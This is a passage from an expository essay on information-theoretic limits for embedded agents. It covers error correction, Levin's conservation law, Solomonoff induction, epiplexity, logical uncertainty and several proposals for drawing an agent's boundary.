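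Wentworth's main physical example is a box of gas, where each layer is the state of all the molecules at one moment. Collisions between molecules are chaotic, so they quickly magnify tiny quantum uncertainties. Before long, the only information left about the starting state is the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume, because these stay constant. This helps explain why we can describe a gas with so few numbers.

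The example depends on the randomness. If the gas were perfectly isolated and followed exact, reversible laws, its complete state at any time would determine its state at every other time. The deterministic constraint would then be the entire state, and no information would disappear.

### Inexact copies can still carry information

A constraint doesn't have to hold exactly at any particular step. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original and throws the original away. They then cut two new pieces to match each of those, discard the old ones, and repeat the process. Each cut is typically off by one millimetre, independently of the others.

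If they made only one new piece each time, the typical error after ten rounds would be √10, or about 3.2 millimetres, and it would keep growing. With doubling, there are 1,024 pieces after ten rounds, and their average length has a typical error of 0.9995 millimetres. Each round adds less error to the average than the one before because its errors are averaged over more cuts. After n rounds the typical error is √(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) millimetres, which is always less than one millimetre.

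The information about the original length survives forever, even though no two layers have exactly the same average. The constraint becomes exact only in the limit. *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions* warns that summaries of the theorem often omit this and wrongly imply that only exact constraints can carry information over long distances.

### Asking again

One reader of Wentworth's essay objected that real communication often doesn't work like the game. If you don't hear what someone said, you can ask them, even a month later. A person can have an insight, forget it, have it again and then put it in a book. In such cases, information seems to vanish for several layers and then return.

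But a layer has to include every record through which the past can affect the future. If you can ask the speaker again, the speaker's memory belongs in the layer. Your information about the message may rise from zero to one bit when you get the answer, but the layer as a whole had that bit throughout. The successive states of your brain alone don't form the kind of chain the theorem requires, because you can write something in a notebook, forget it, and read it later.

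Rediscovery works the same way. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, most biologists overlooked them, and other botanists rediscovered them around 1900. Even if every copy of Mendel's paper had burned, pea plants would still have carried the information about inheritance, though no experiment could have recovered his exact wording.

The reader suggested that the ability to recover information matters more than its presence at each stage. For a layer as a whole, the two are equivalent, because mutual information measures how much someone with access to the whole layer could learn about the source.

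### Is the theorem a tautology?

This reply makes exceptions to the theorem hard to find, but it also supports the complaint that the theorem establishes very little. Another reader called the mathematics close to a tautology. *Natural Abstractions*, by Erik, Leon and Lawrence, gives a precise version with a full proof, in which the shared quantity is the probability distribution for the source given the layer. In this version, a new layer supports the same beliefs about the source as the previous one, in the limit. This holds whether the chain keeps all the information or loses all of it.

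The theorem does not show that the surviving information is simple. Wentworth had cited it as a reason to expect that distant parts of a large system interact only through a few numbers, as in the gas. Erik and his co-authors replied that it implies nothing about how many numbers are needed, and Wentworth later accepted that he had claimed too much. The theorem also doesn't specify how quickly information disappears, which matters for any agent with a finite lifetime.

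Without a chain, mostly just the limit on total losses still applies. Suppose 1,000 instruments together carry at most one bit about whether a storm is coming, and we remove them one at a time. We can't lose more than one bit in total, so at least one removal loses no more than a thousandth of a bit. The instruments left after that removal can almost completely replace the one we removed. Wentworth hypothesizes that useful concepts correspond to information with this kind of redundancy, but the arithmetic doesn't establish this.

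The theorem also implies that an agent can keep information for a long time only if it loses extremely little at each step. An agent with noisy parts can do this by correcting errors before they accumulate.

### One bit through a hundred relays

Suppose a chain of relays passes on one random bit, and each relay gets it wrong 1% of the time. After 100 relays, the bit is correct with probability

(1 + 0.98¹⁰⁰)/2 = 56.6%,

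so only 0.013 bits of information about the original remain.

Now suppose each relay holds three copies. Each new copy is the majority of the three old ones, except that it comes out wrong 1% of the time. The majority of the new copies differs from the majority of the old ones only if at least two go wrong together, which happens with probability 3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³, or about 0.03%. After 100 relays, the majority is correct 97.1% of the time and carries 0.81 bits. The following table shows how many bits remain with different numbers of copies:

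| Relays | One copy | Three copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10^−18 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | less than 10^−175 | 5 × 10^−6 | 0.57 |

The numbers in every column only fall, as the data-processing inequality requires. Taking a majority vote removes errors while the correct copies still outnumber the wrong ones, so fewer errors reach the next relay.

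Extra copies alone would help little. If three separate chains each passed on one copy, and someone took the majority only at the end, the result would be correct 59.9% of the time and carry 0.028 bits.

### What error correction uses up

Three copies take three times as much memory as one. Correcting them also requires removing the entropy that errors add. The majority operation turns eight possible states of the three copies into two, so it discards the record of which copy, if any, was wrong. With a 1% error rate, that record contains about 0.24 bits on average. Over 100 relays, the chain discards about 24 bits to preserve 0.81 bits.

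An agent can correct errors reversibly by writing a record of them into blank memory. Without compression, each record takes two bits because there are four possibilities: all the copies agree, or the first, second or third differs from the others. Once the memory is full, Landauer's principle sets the minimum heat for erasing the record at about 0.17 kT per relay. An agent that can no longer get rid of entropy this way can't keep correcting errors for long, even if it still has all its copies.

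### Reliable computers from unreliable parts

Computing with noisy parts is harder than storing a bit, because the parts that correct errors also make errors. In 1952 lectures, John von Neumann showed that reliable computation is still possible if the parts fail rarely enough. He replaced each wire with a bundle of wires that all carry the same bit, and repeatedly took majorities within the bundle.

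Suppose a majority gate has three inputs that are each wrong with probability x, independently of each other, and the gate itself fails with probability ε. Its output is then wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3x² − 2x³).

If ε is 1% and the inputs start out correct, the error rate rises to about 1.03% and stays there, however many stages follow. If ε is more than 1/6, the error rate drifts to 50% and the information disappears. Even when ε is below 1/6, the final answer can't be more reliable than the gate that produces it.

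The formula assumes that the errors at each gate's inputs are independent. They aren't independent in the chain with three copies, because all the new copies depend on the same three old ones. If two old copies are wrong at the same time, the error spreads to all the new ones. Larger bundles make this rarer, but no finite number of copies can prevent it for ever.

A 1% error rate has the same effect as replacing a copy with a fair coin toss 2% of the time. With three copies, the chance that coin tosses replace all of them in the same round is 0.02³, or 1 in 125,000. After such a round, no information about the original bit remains, whatever method of correction the system uses. With m copies the chance is 0.02^m, which is never zero.

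The chance of failure can be small enough not to matter. With 21 copies and one round of correction per second, the majority would change by mistake only about once in a billion years. Because the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of copies, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the storage time. *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy, 2018) proves that layers of logarithmic size are enough even when each part receives signals from only a fixed number of others. In branching networks like the one for the strings, where each part copies only one earlier part, the layers have to grow exponentially.

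### Can a noisy system remember for ever?

An infinite system can't lose all its copies of a bit at once, so it might keep the bit forever. Mathematicians study this question using cellular automata like the Game of Life, but with noise that can put any cell into any state. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (Gács, 2023) describes how much the answer depends on the shape of the grid and the rule for correcting errors.

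Majority voting, the obvious way to protect information from noise, fails in a single row of cells. Suppose every cell starts at 0 and repeatedly takes the majority value of itself and its two neighbours. Noise occasionally creates a long block of 1s. The majority rule has no effect inside the block, and noise moves its two ends at random. The block eventually disappears, but the average time this takes is infinite, and other blocks keep forming in the meantime.

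Suppose each cell in a flat grid takes the majority of itself and its four neighbours. Without noise, a square block of wrong cells stays as it is, since even a corner cell has two wrong neighbours. Andrei Toom found that a lopsided rule removes such blocks. Each cell takes the majority of itself, the cell above and the cell to the right. The top-right corner of the block now has two correct neighbours, so it becomes correct, and the cells to its left and below it become correct in the next step. A block ten cells wide disappears in 19 steps. Toom proved that an infinite grid with this rule keeps some information about its starting state forever if the noise is weak enough.

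In 1986, Gács proved that a noisy row of cells can do the same, which mathematicians had long thought unlikely. He gave a fuller account in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*. According to *Fixed Point Constructions in Tilings and Cellular Automata* (2021), his row corrects clusters of errors at every scale by simulating itself. Like the square tiles that contain their own rules, blocks of cells act as single cells of the same automaton, and so do blocks of blocks. Larger blocks can therefore repair damage too extensive for smaller ones. Gács and Ilir Çapuni have since applied the same ideas to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

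Gács's automaton is so complicated that its behaviour under noise is still only partly understood. *A perturbed cellular automaton with two phase transitions for the ergodicity* (2025) describes a related automaton that switches more than once between keeping and losing information about its past as the noise increases, so less noise doesn't always mean better memory.

None of these systems has to be an agent. An ordinary magnet can store a bit in its direction of magnetisation, because each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. It doesn't need a steady supply of blank memory, because the heat that knocks an atom out of line comes from the surroundings and goes back to them when the atom returns. But even a weak magnetic field in the opposite direction will eventually reverse the magnet. Toom's rule, by contrast, can withstand noise that favours one value over the other. Charles Bennett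 and Geoffrey Grinstein argued in 1985 that its irreversibility makes this possible, so the extra protection requires getting rid of entropy.

Agents can also choose which information to protect, whereas a magnet preserves whatever direction it happens to be magnetized in. A librarian who restores an old manuscript preserves the text but wipes off the dust, which also carries information about the past. She can direct copying, correction and energy towards the records she expects someone to need.

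## Can an agent compute information that it never received?

Error correction can only preserve information that an agent already has, and by the data-processing inequality no other kind of processing can add to it. Yet people and machines do seem to learn things by computing. The number 8,051, for example, is the product of the primes 83 and 97. The number completely determines its factors, so

H(factors | number) = 0,

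and finding them provides no information in Shannon's sense. The same holds for a 617-digit product of two large primes. But many encryption systems rely on the difficulty of factoring such numbers, and anyone who factors one can read the messages it protects. It would be odd to say that this person has learned nothing.

The reverse can happen too. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer one, such as a million bits from a 128-bit seed. There are only 2^128 possible seeds, so the output has at most 128 bits of entropy. But an observer without the seed can't tell a good generator's output from a million coin tosses. Testing every seed at a billion billion per second would take about 11 trillion years.

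Shannon's measure gives these results because it describes an observer with unlimited computing power, who sees every consequence of the data at once.

### The shortest program for a string

Algorithmic information is a property of a single string, unlike entropy, which is a property of a random source. The algorithmic information in a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A string of a million zeros contains very little, because a short loop prints it. But fewer than one in a million strings of a given length have a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two languages.

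This measure doesn't solve either puzzle, because it ignores how long the program runs. A short program can factor any number by trying every possible divisor, so the factors add almost nothing to the number's algorithmic information. The algorithmic information in the million pseudorandom bits is at most the 128 bits of the seed plus the length of the generator's code.

What the measure does provide is a version of the data-processing inequality for individual strings. The algorithmic mutual information between x and y is the number of bits we save by describing them together:

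I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y).

In 1974 the computer scientist Leonid Levin stated a conservation law for this quantity. Vereshchagin (2019), in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974*, puts it as follows. For any algorithm A,

I(A(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + c_A,

where c_A depends on the algorithm but not on x or y. The constant is necessary because the algorithm might contain the answer. A program that prints y outputs a great deal of information about y, but that information was already in the program.

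The proof resembles the one for the data-processing inequality. The algorithm computes A(x) from x, so the pair (x, A(x)) carries the same information about y as x, up to a constant. The pair also carries at least as much information about y as A(x) alone, again up to a constant.

In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, which first appeared in 1984, Levin (2026) compares the law to an interrogation: "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!" Levin also proves that tossing coins is unlikely to help, because the chance of gaining m bits about y from random digits is at most about 2^−m. For example, an agent that guesses the first 20 digits of a random binary string will be right about once in a million attempts. A correct guess carries 20 bits about the string, but the agent can't tell that it is correct.

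Vereshchagin describes an exception for computations that never end. Suppose a machine receives a number n, runs every program of up to n bits in parallel, and writes down each result as it appears. The list eventually stops growing. The finished list contains at least roughly n bits of information, because anyone who had it could name a string that no program of up to n bits can print. If n is 1,000, an input of about ten bits produces a list with at least roughly a thousand bits of information. But nobody can tell when the list is finished, since any program still running might print one more string.

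Levin also applies the idea to mathematics. No short program can generate the list of all true statements of arithmetic shorter than ten billion symbols. Under his Independence Postulate, anything a physical process produces, such as the library of all mathematical publications, shares hardly any information with this list. Mathematicians have proved many statements on the list, but they did so from axioms short enough to write down. The conservation law supports the postulate but doesn't prove it, because the postulate is also a claim about which physical processes exist.

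### No free lunch with nineteen numbers

If processing adds no information, it is unclear how an agent can use what it has seen to predict what it hasn't. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with an unknown function f that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. The agent learns that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0).

The three observations fit 19^16 functions, about 288 quintillion, which are evenly divided among the 19 possible values of f(0). An agent that starts out considering all functions equally likely therefore learns nothing about f(0) from the observations and still gives each value a probability of 1/19. Most people, however, would guess that f(x) = x and predict 0.

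One of the alternatives is

f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9,

where we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19. This also fits the observations, and it predicts that f(0) = 9. It looks contrived, but it belongs to a family of 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. The straight lines, ax + b, also form a family of 361. The data don't favour either family.

Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. Experience with earlier problems doesn't get around them, because guessing the next problem from earlier ones is a problem of the same kind. Evolution doesn't get around them either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each born with a fixed function. Each day the creatures are given a number, and only those whose function returns that same number survive. After 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three numbers correctly. But if the first generation contained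 all functions equally often, only one survivor in 19 will get the next new number right.

Real organisms generalise better than this. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that molecules form simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones, so the starting population was not uniform. An agent likewise needs some initial preference among hypotheses, which also follows from the same paper's argument about blank memory.

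### What it takes to beat Solomonoff induction

They recommend the preference of Solomonoff induction, which predicts with the same weighted mixture of programs as AIXI and so favours short programs. The earlier guarantee for Bayesian forecasters implies that the mixture's total surprise exceeds that of any single program by at most about that program's length.

One objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language, and we could always invent a language in which the contrived cubic is very short. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by letting the programs consult everything the observer already has, which they call its information vantage point. They then favour whatever a short program can produce from that information.

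Suppose an AI program reaches the world through a command shell, where it types instructions to a computer. Its vantage point consists of the shell, the files on its disks and whatever it can find over the network. A command of 28 characters can fetch the text of *Hamlet*, so the play is easy to reach despite its length, but someone else's private files and next year's share prices are not. An engineer can give the program everything she knows, but she can't create more information about next year. A library of every possible book would contain the share prices, but it wouldn't help, because the directions to the right book would be as long as the book.

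The regret theorem limits how much better any other predictor could do. Let q be everything in the vantage point, x the data, and p the code of a rival predictor. Up to a constant,

surprise of Solomonoff induction − surprise of the rival ≤ I_q(p:x).

Both surprises are totals over the data, in bits. I_q(p:x) is how much Solomonoff induction's surprise would fall if it were given p as well as q.

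The proof begins with the case where Solomonoff induction has access to p. It can then run the rival as one of its own programs, so its surprise is at most a constant greater than the rival's. By definition, removing p raises its surprise by I_q(p:x). Without p, its surprise therefore exceeds the rival's by at most I_q(p:x) plus the constant.

For example, suppose the data are the results of 100 matches next season, each as unpredictable as a coin toss. A rival whose code happens to contain all the results has zero surprise, while Solomonoff induction has about 100 bits of surprise. The theorem allows this gap because the rival's code contains 100 bits of information about the results. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a version of Levin's law, which implies that no short program could reliably have written that code from the vantage point, even with random guessing. A billion random digits in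 a rival's code would give it no advantage if they were unrelated to the matches.

The theorem scores predictions by surprise, which lets a predictor hedge by giving both outcomes some probability. It fails if we count mistakes instead. For any predictor that must answer 0 or 1, there is a sequence in which every digit is the opposite of what the predictor answers. On that sequence, either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time, although neither rule contains any information about the data. The question that defeats Laplace's demon is constructed in the same way. When the predictor is Solomonoff induction, though, no program can compute the sequence, so it may never occur in practice.

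The theorem also does not account for computing time. Like AIXI, Solomonoff induction is not computable, but we can approximate it by running all programs at once and halving a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. A rival program 100 bits long then runs about 10^30 times more slowly than it would alone. Ebtekar and colleagues say that with infinite computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the design behind current language models. Their theorem therefore does not count the work of discovering it.

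### Information that a limited observer can use

Levin also proposed a measure that counts such work. It adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so that each doubling of the time adds one bit. The 617-digit number from the start of this section has about 2,048 bits, and each of its prime factors has about 1,024. Trying every possible divisor takes up to 2^1,024 steps, so this method scores about 1,024 bits, as many as it takes to write the factor down. Better methods for ordinary computers reduce the score to somewhat over 100 bits.

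Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead build the observer's limits into the definition of information. They start with a set V of predictors that the observer is able to run. The uncertainty H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise at Y that any predictor in V can achieve after seeing X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without X. The usable information in X about Y is

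I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. Otherwise, processing can increase it.

For example, say we toss two fair coins, record each result as 0 or 1, and let Y be 1 if the results differ and 0 if they match. Suppose each of the observer's predictors can look at only one of the two records. Neither record alone reveals anything about Y, so the usable information is zero, although the two records together determine Y. If a simple circuit then replaces the first record with Y, the observer can read Y directly, and the usable information rises from zero to one bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the same effect for linear predictors, which can't use information that a representation encodes in a highly non-linear way.

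The proof of the data-processing inequality relied on the fact that a processed copy adds nothing for someone who already has the original. This is true only if that person could have done the processing themselves; otherwise, the copy can be useful to them.

Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which we can apply to the weather sensor. Suppose the sensor encrypts each reading with a published key that contains the 617-digit number, and adds random padding so that equal readings look different. An agent that intercepts a message has 0.531 bits of information about tomorrow's rain in Shannon's sense, but can presumably use almost none of it. If the agent factors the number, it can decrypt the message and use all 0.531 bits.

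Computation can make the bits that the agent received usable, but it can't raise the usable information above the mutual information. Before the message, rain and no rain are equally likely, so a limited observer's uncertainty and Shannon's are both one bit. After the message, the limited observer's uncertainty is never lower than Shannon's H(Y|X), so the message can't reduce it by more than the mutual information.

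### Epiplexity

The last step of that argument fails if the observer's starting uncertainty is greater than the Shannon entropy, as it is with the million pseudorandom bits. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, analyse this case by separating what a limited observer can learn from what looks random to it. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit, they choose the one that minimises

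length of the program + average surprise at the data.

The program's length is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure the observer can extract. The average surprise is the time-bounded entropy, the randomness that remains.

Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a good pseudorandom generator has time-bounded entropy close to its full length and epiplexity close to a small constant. For the observer in our example, a deterministic program has turned 128 bits of entropy into nearly a million. If the observer then receives the seed and runs the generator, all of that entropy disappears. The theorem describes what happens as seeds grow longer, so it doesn't guarantee this result for a 128-bit seed. It also assumes that good generators exist, which is widely believed but unproved.

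The generator creates apparent randomness but no structure. To test whether computation can create structure too, Finzi and colleagues used rows of 64 cells that change by simple rules, like a one-dimensional Game of Life. They trained language models to predict each row after 48 steps from its starting state:

| Rule | Progress in training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly learned to predict the row | Low | Low |
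| 30 | None | Low | High |
| 54 | Kept improving with more computation | High | Medium |

There are 256 rules of this type, so eight bits can specify any of them. In all three cases the starting row determines the final row, so the final row adds zero bits by Shannon's measure. The cases differ in what a limited observer can work out about the final row.

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, is a larger example. It used no human games, and the rules of chess and the learning algorithm are both short, so by Shannon's or Kolmogorov's measure it learned almost nothing. Yet it plays at a superhuman level, and its network stores megabytes of learned numbers. Epiplexity is meant to measure this kind of learning.

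The order of the data also matters to a limited observer. Someone who sees two primes can easily predict their product, but someone who sees the product first has to factor it to predict the primes. The total Shannon information is the same in either order. Finzi and colleagues found a similar effect with records of chess games. Models given the final position before the moves predicted the data less well than models given the moves first, but they extracted more structure.

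These measurements are rough. The simpler of two methods adds up how far a model's error during training stays above its final error, and its estimates are typically several times larger than those of the stricter method. The theory guarantees only that the epiplexity of some data grows with the logarithm of their length, far less than the experiments suggest for natural data. High epiplexity also doesn't ensure that the structure is useful for any particular task.

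### Uncertainty about logic

Alexei, the video-game player, needs none of these measures because he already knows everything that follows from the rules of each game. Emmy doesn't, so she faces logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty because it gives probability 1 to anything that follows logically from what is certain. Demski and Garrabrant therefore list combining logic with probability as an open problem for embedded agents.

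Suppose Emmy wants to know whether a particular 1,000-digit odd number is prime. About 1 in 1,150 such numbers is prime, so she can reasonably start with that probability. She then adds up the digits and finds that the number is not divisible by 3. Her probability rises to about 1 in 770, although she has observed nothing new.

Usable information can measure how much such a calculation helps on average over many numbers, but it doesn't determine what probability Emmy should give to this one being prime. Suppose V contains one predictor that always outputs "prime" and another that always outputs "not prime". For a single fixed number, one of them is right, so the measured uncertainty is zero, even though Emmy doesn't know which to use.

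The difficulty is greater when an agent reasons about its own choice. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either five dollars or ten. It searches for proofs about what it would get in each case. If it finds a proof that taking the five pays more, it takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten.

In logic, "if I take the ten, I get nothing" counts as true whenever the agent doesn't take the ten. If the agent proved both this statement and "if I take the five, I get five", it would take the five, which would make both statements true. By Löb's theorem, a statement has a proof if we can prove that a proof of it would make it true. With enough time, the agent finds that proof and takes the five dollars. If it had stopped searching earlier, it would have taken the ten.

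### Which measure for which purpose

We measure what an agent can learn about the world with mutual information, or with algorithmic information if we have individual strings and no known probabilities. The conservation laws for both apply to any computation, whether or not an agent performs it.

To measure what an agent can do before a deadline, we have to account for its computing power. Under such a measure, factoring a large number counts as learning something. But the amount of usable information then depends on which predictors the agent can run and how much time it has, so two agents with identical memories can have different amounts.

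For energy, the right measure depends on whether we want to know what physics permits or what a particular agent can achieve. Takahashi and Hayashi derive their limit on learning per joule for mutual information. They recommend epiplexity for practical tests, but don't assume that the two are equal. Such measures can differ widely, as they do for the pseudorandom bits. An agent that has the seed can clear the million bits by running the generator in reverse. It then has to erase only the seed, which releases at least about 4 × 10^−19 joules of heat at room temperature. An agent without the seed has no practical way to find it and must erase all million bits, which releases at least 3 × 10^−15 joules, nearly 8,000 times as much.

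## Do the limits depend on what counts as the agent?

An agent that has the seed of a pseudorandom string can erase the string using almost no energy. If the seed is written on paper in a drawer, whether the agent has it depends on whether the drawer counts as part of the agent. Most limits on agents raise the same difficulty, because the theorems behind them assume the agent and environment are already separate. The Touchette-Lloyd theorem needs separate variables for the environment and the action, the second law with feedback needs a system and a memory, and Breuer's theorem needs an observer who is one part of the whole.

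*Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) lists a clear distinction between agent and environment as the first strong assumption behind a standard definition of intelligence. An embedded agent has no predefined boundary. Its atoms obey the same laws as the atoms around it, so someone has to decide which atoms count as part of the agent.

### One event, several accounts

A closed system of two bits shows how much this decision matters. Let bit A be the agent and bit E the environment. A starts at 0, and E is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Two things then happen:

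1. The agent measures: A flips if E is 1.
2. The agent acts: E flips if A is 1.

Both steps are reversible, since repeating either one undoes it. Measuring makes A a copy of E. Acting then sets E to 0, while A keeps E's old value. If the agent wants to repeat the process, it also has to reset A, which it can do by passing the contents to a heat bath outside the two-bit system. The table gives the entropies in bits:

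| | Agent | Environment | Mutual information | Agent and environment together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After measuring | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After acting | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After resetting A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reversible laws keep the entropy of a closed system constant. Measuring and acting seem to break this rule if we count only the environment, which loses a bit of entropy. The rule holds once we include the agent, because the uncertainty has moved into A. After the reset, the environment and agent together have one bit less entropy than they started with, so we also have to include the heat bath, where that entropy has gone.

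For any reversible change inside a closed system of agent and environment,

fall in H(E) = rise in H(A) + fall in I(A;E).

From before the measurement to after the action, the environment loses one bit of entropy and the agent gains one. If we start counting after the measurement instead, the agent's entropy doesn't change. The environment still loses one bit, but the agent uses up one bit of mutual information with the environment.

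We can also apply the Touchette-Lloyd theorem to this event in two ways. If the action is the value of A after measuring, it carries one bit about E. ΔH_blind is zero, as with the door and its button, so the theorem allows a reduction of at most one bit, which is exactly how much disappears. Alternatively, we can treat both steps as a machine that the agent switches on. The agent then has no information about E, and the machine works like the funnel, so ΔH_blind is one bit. The inequality holds either way, but the agent counts as blind only in the second description.

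### Markov blankets

We could try to find the boundary in the system's behaviour instead of choosing it. A Markov blanket is a set of variables through which all influence between the inside and outside of something passes. In a house with a thermostat, for example, the thermometer's reading and the heater's setting form a blanket around the thermostat's internal switch. The weather affects the switch only through the thermometer, and the switch affects the house only through the heater. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in his work on networks of probabilities, and the neuroscientist Karl Friston later used it to describe living things.

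Having a blanket doesn't make something an agent. In the Game of Life, the ring of cells around any patch is a blanket for one time step, even if the patch is empty.

Physical boundaries also leak. A cosmic ray can flip a bit inside a robot without passing through a sensor, and heat escapes through the casing. One remedy is to ignore leaks below some threshold, but then the number of agents may depend on the threshold. When a programmer tried to find agents this way in simulated data, the method merged agents that shared resources, because too much information passed between them. The method also treats separate solar panels as a single agent if they respond to the sun in the same way.

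An agent's boundary can also move. A glider in the Game of Life is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. After twelve steps it occupies none of its original cells, so it can't be defined as a fixed set of cells. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, notes that methods that identify structures separately at each moment then have to match them up over time. This matching usually fails when similar structures collide, and Biehl finds the same problem in Friston's use of Markov blankets.

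Biehl looks instead for patterns that extend through both space and time. A pattern counts as an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. For example, half an organism rarely exists without the other half. But soap bubbles also pass this test, so an entity that passes is only a candidate for being an agent. Biehl also defines action and perception for such entities, but not goals.

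### An agent that its environment computes

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the dualistic separation between an agent and its environment. They put the agent's memory and program inside the environment, which can read and change them. The environment also runs the program, so the agent has only as much computing power as the environment supplies.

Their final definition has no separate actions or observations. The agent at step t is a string of bits, π_t, and the environment produces the next string with probability ρ. The value of a history is

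V(π₁…π_(t−1)) = Σ ρ(π_t | π₁…π_(t−1)) [γ_t u(π₁…π_t) + V(π₁…π_t)].

The sum runs over all possible next strings, u scores the history so far, and γ_t is the weight on step t. The best agent is the starting program with the highest value among those no longer than a fixed length.

For example, suppose the world is a cellular automaton and the agent starts as a small square of cells. Part of the square is its "heart", a pattern that scores 1 at each step while it survives. Gliders from outside can destroy the heart, so a good agent may need to learn to avoid them. As soon as the agent and its surroundings interact, the boundary between them may blur or disappear. The agent may drift away from its original cells, and π_t is then just the part of the world that u scores.

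This framework sets the agent's boundary once, around the starting program, so the limit on that program's length is clear. But how much the agent can store an hour later depends on how wide we make the window. Someone also has to supply ρ, which amounts to a description of the universe. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the framework gives no way to calculate ρ.

### An agent as a computation

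Another approach identifies an agent by the program it runs, wherever that program is. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, uses hypotheses that cover both physical states and the results of computations. An operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe runs. This lets an agent locate itself in the universe, and different hypotheses can describe the physical world in completely different terms.

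The theory replaces single probabilities with sets of probability distributions, which can express that an agent has no definite odds for some outcome. With ordinary probabilities, the bridge transform would imply that nearly every program is always running. A difficulty with the theory is that it restricts what an agent can want. The agent can never consider a world worse because it runs an extra computation, but most people would object to running a detailed simulation of someone in agony.

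This way of defining the agent also changes how we count memory. Two robots with the same program and the same past experiences have twice as much hardware as one, but they would presumably contain only one agent.

### A boundary from physical efficiency

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) proposes calculating the agent's boundary from the physics. The agent and its environment interact through ports, which form a Markov blanket. To find the agent's effect, Fagan compares what happens with what would have happened if the port had stayed passive. If an agent watches an avalanche that would have happened anyway, the avalanche doesn't count as its effect.

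Fagan measures intelligence as the useful work an agent brings about per nat of information it irreversibly processes. A related measure divides the work by the information the agent preserves. The physically meaningful agent is the system enclosed by the smallest boundary that maximises these efficiencies.

This still requires someone to decide which work is useful and at what scale to describe the system. A ratio may also select the wrong part of the system. Suppose an operator studies a flood forecast and presses a button, which triggers a relay that opens a dam. The same water flows whether we draw the boundary around the operator or the relay, but the relay processes far less information, so it would count as more intelligent than the operator unless some further condition excludes it.

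### Information that a system needs to survive

Another way to identify agents is by what they use their information for. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs to keep existing. They test for it by scrambling the correlations between system and environment and comparing how well the system survives with and without the scrambling.

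Some birds hide food in a forest and remember where it is. If we place each bird in a random environment, its memories no longer match the hiding places, and it is more likely to die within a year. If we swap rocks between fields, they crumble no faster than before. A hurricane needs a constant supply of energy, but moving it to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air makes little difference to its survival over the next hour.

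Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure survival by how low the system's own entropy stays. Living things can occupy only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of their atoms. For the bacterium *E. coli*, they cite an estimate of about one in 2^46,000,000. Low entropy is necessary for staying within such a small set but not sufficient, since a human who turned into a rhinoceros would still have low entropy.

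To find out how much of the information matters, they scramble as much as possible without affecting survival and count what remains. In one of their models, food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row. A creature starts in the middle and knows exactly where the food is, so it has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information. But it can eat anything at most one place away. It therefore only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in one of the three middle places, which takes

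2 × 0.2 × log₂ 5 + 0.6 × log₂(5/3) = 1.37 bits.

About 59% of its information is semantic. Some information can also be harmful. For example, a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better if we scrambled what it senses.

A single bit of information can gain an agent far more energy than it takes to acquire. Suppose a hamburger that supplies a million joules is in one of two places, and an agent has time to visit only one. Knowing where the hamburger is gains the agent half a million joules on average. The minimum work for acquiring that bit, kT ln 2, is negligible by comparison. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that the environment, or an outsider who sets up the situation, may supply this work instead of the agent. Acquiring the bit can then take no work from the agent but still take work when the environment or outsider is included.

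The amount of semantic information depends on how we divide the world, the period we consider and the starting probabilities. For example, scrambling the birds' memories would hardly affect their survival over a minute. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest finding agents automatically by searching for the divisions and periods with the most semantic information, but they leave this search to future work.

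Their test also ties agency to survival, which doesn't suit every agent. A parcel-sorting robot's information about parcels doesn't help it survive, unless the period is long enough for its owner to scrap it if it sorts badly.

### Swapping the agent and the environment

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, show that the standard framework treats agents and environments symmetrically. An agent is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next action, given all the signals exchanged so far. An environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation from the same kind of history. Swapping the words "action" and "observation" therefore turns every agent into an environment, and vice versa.

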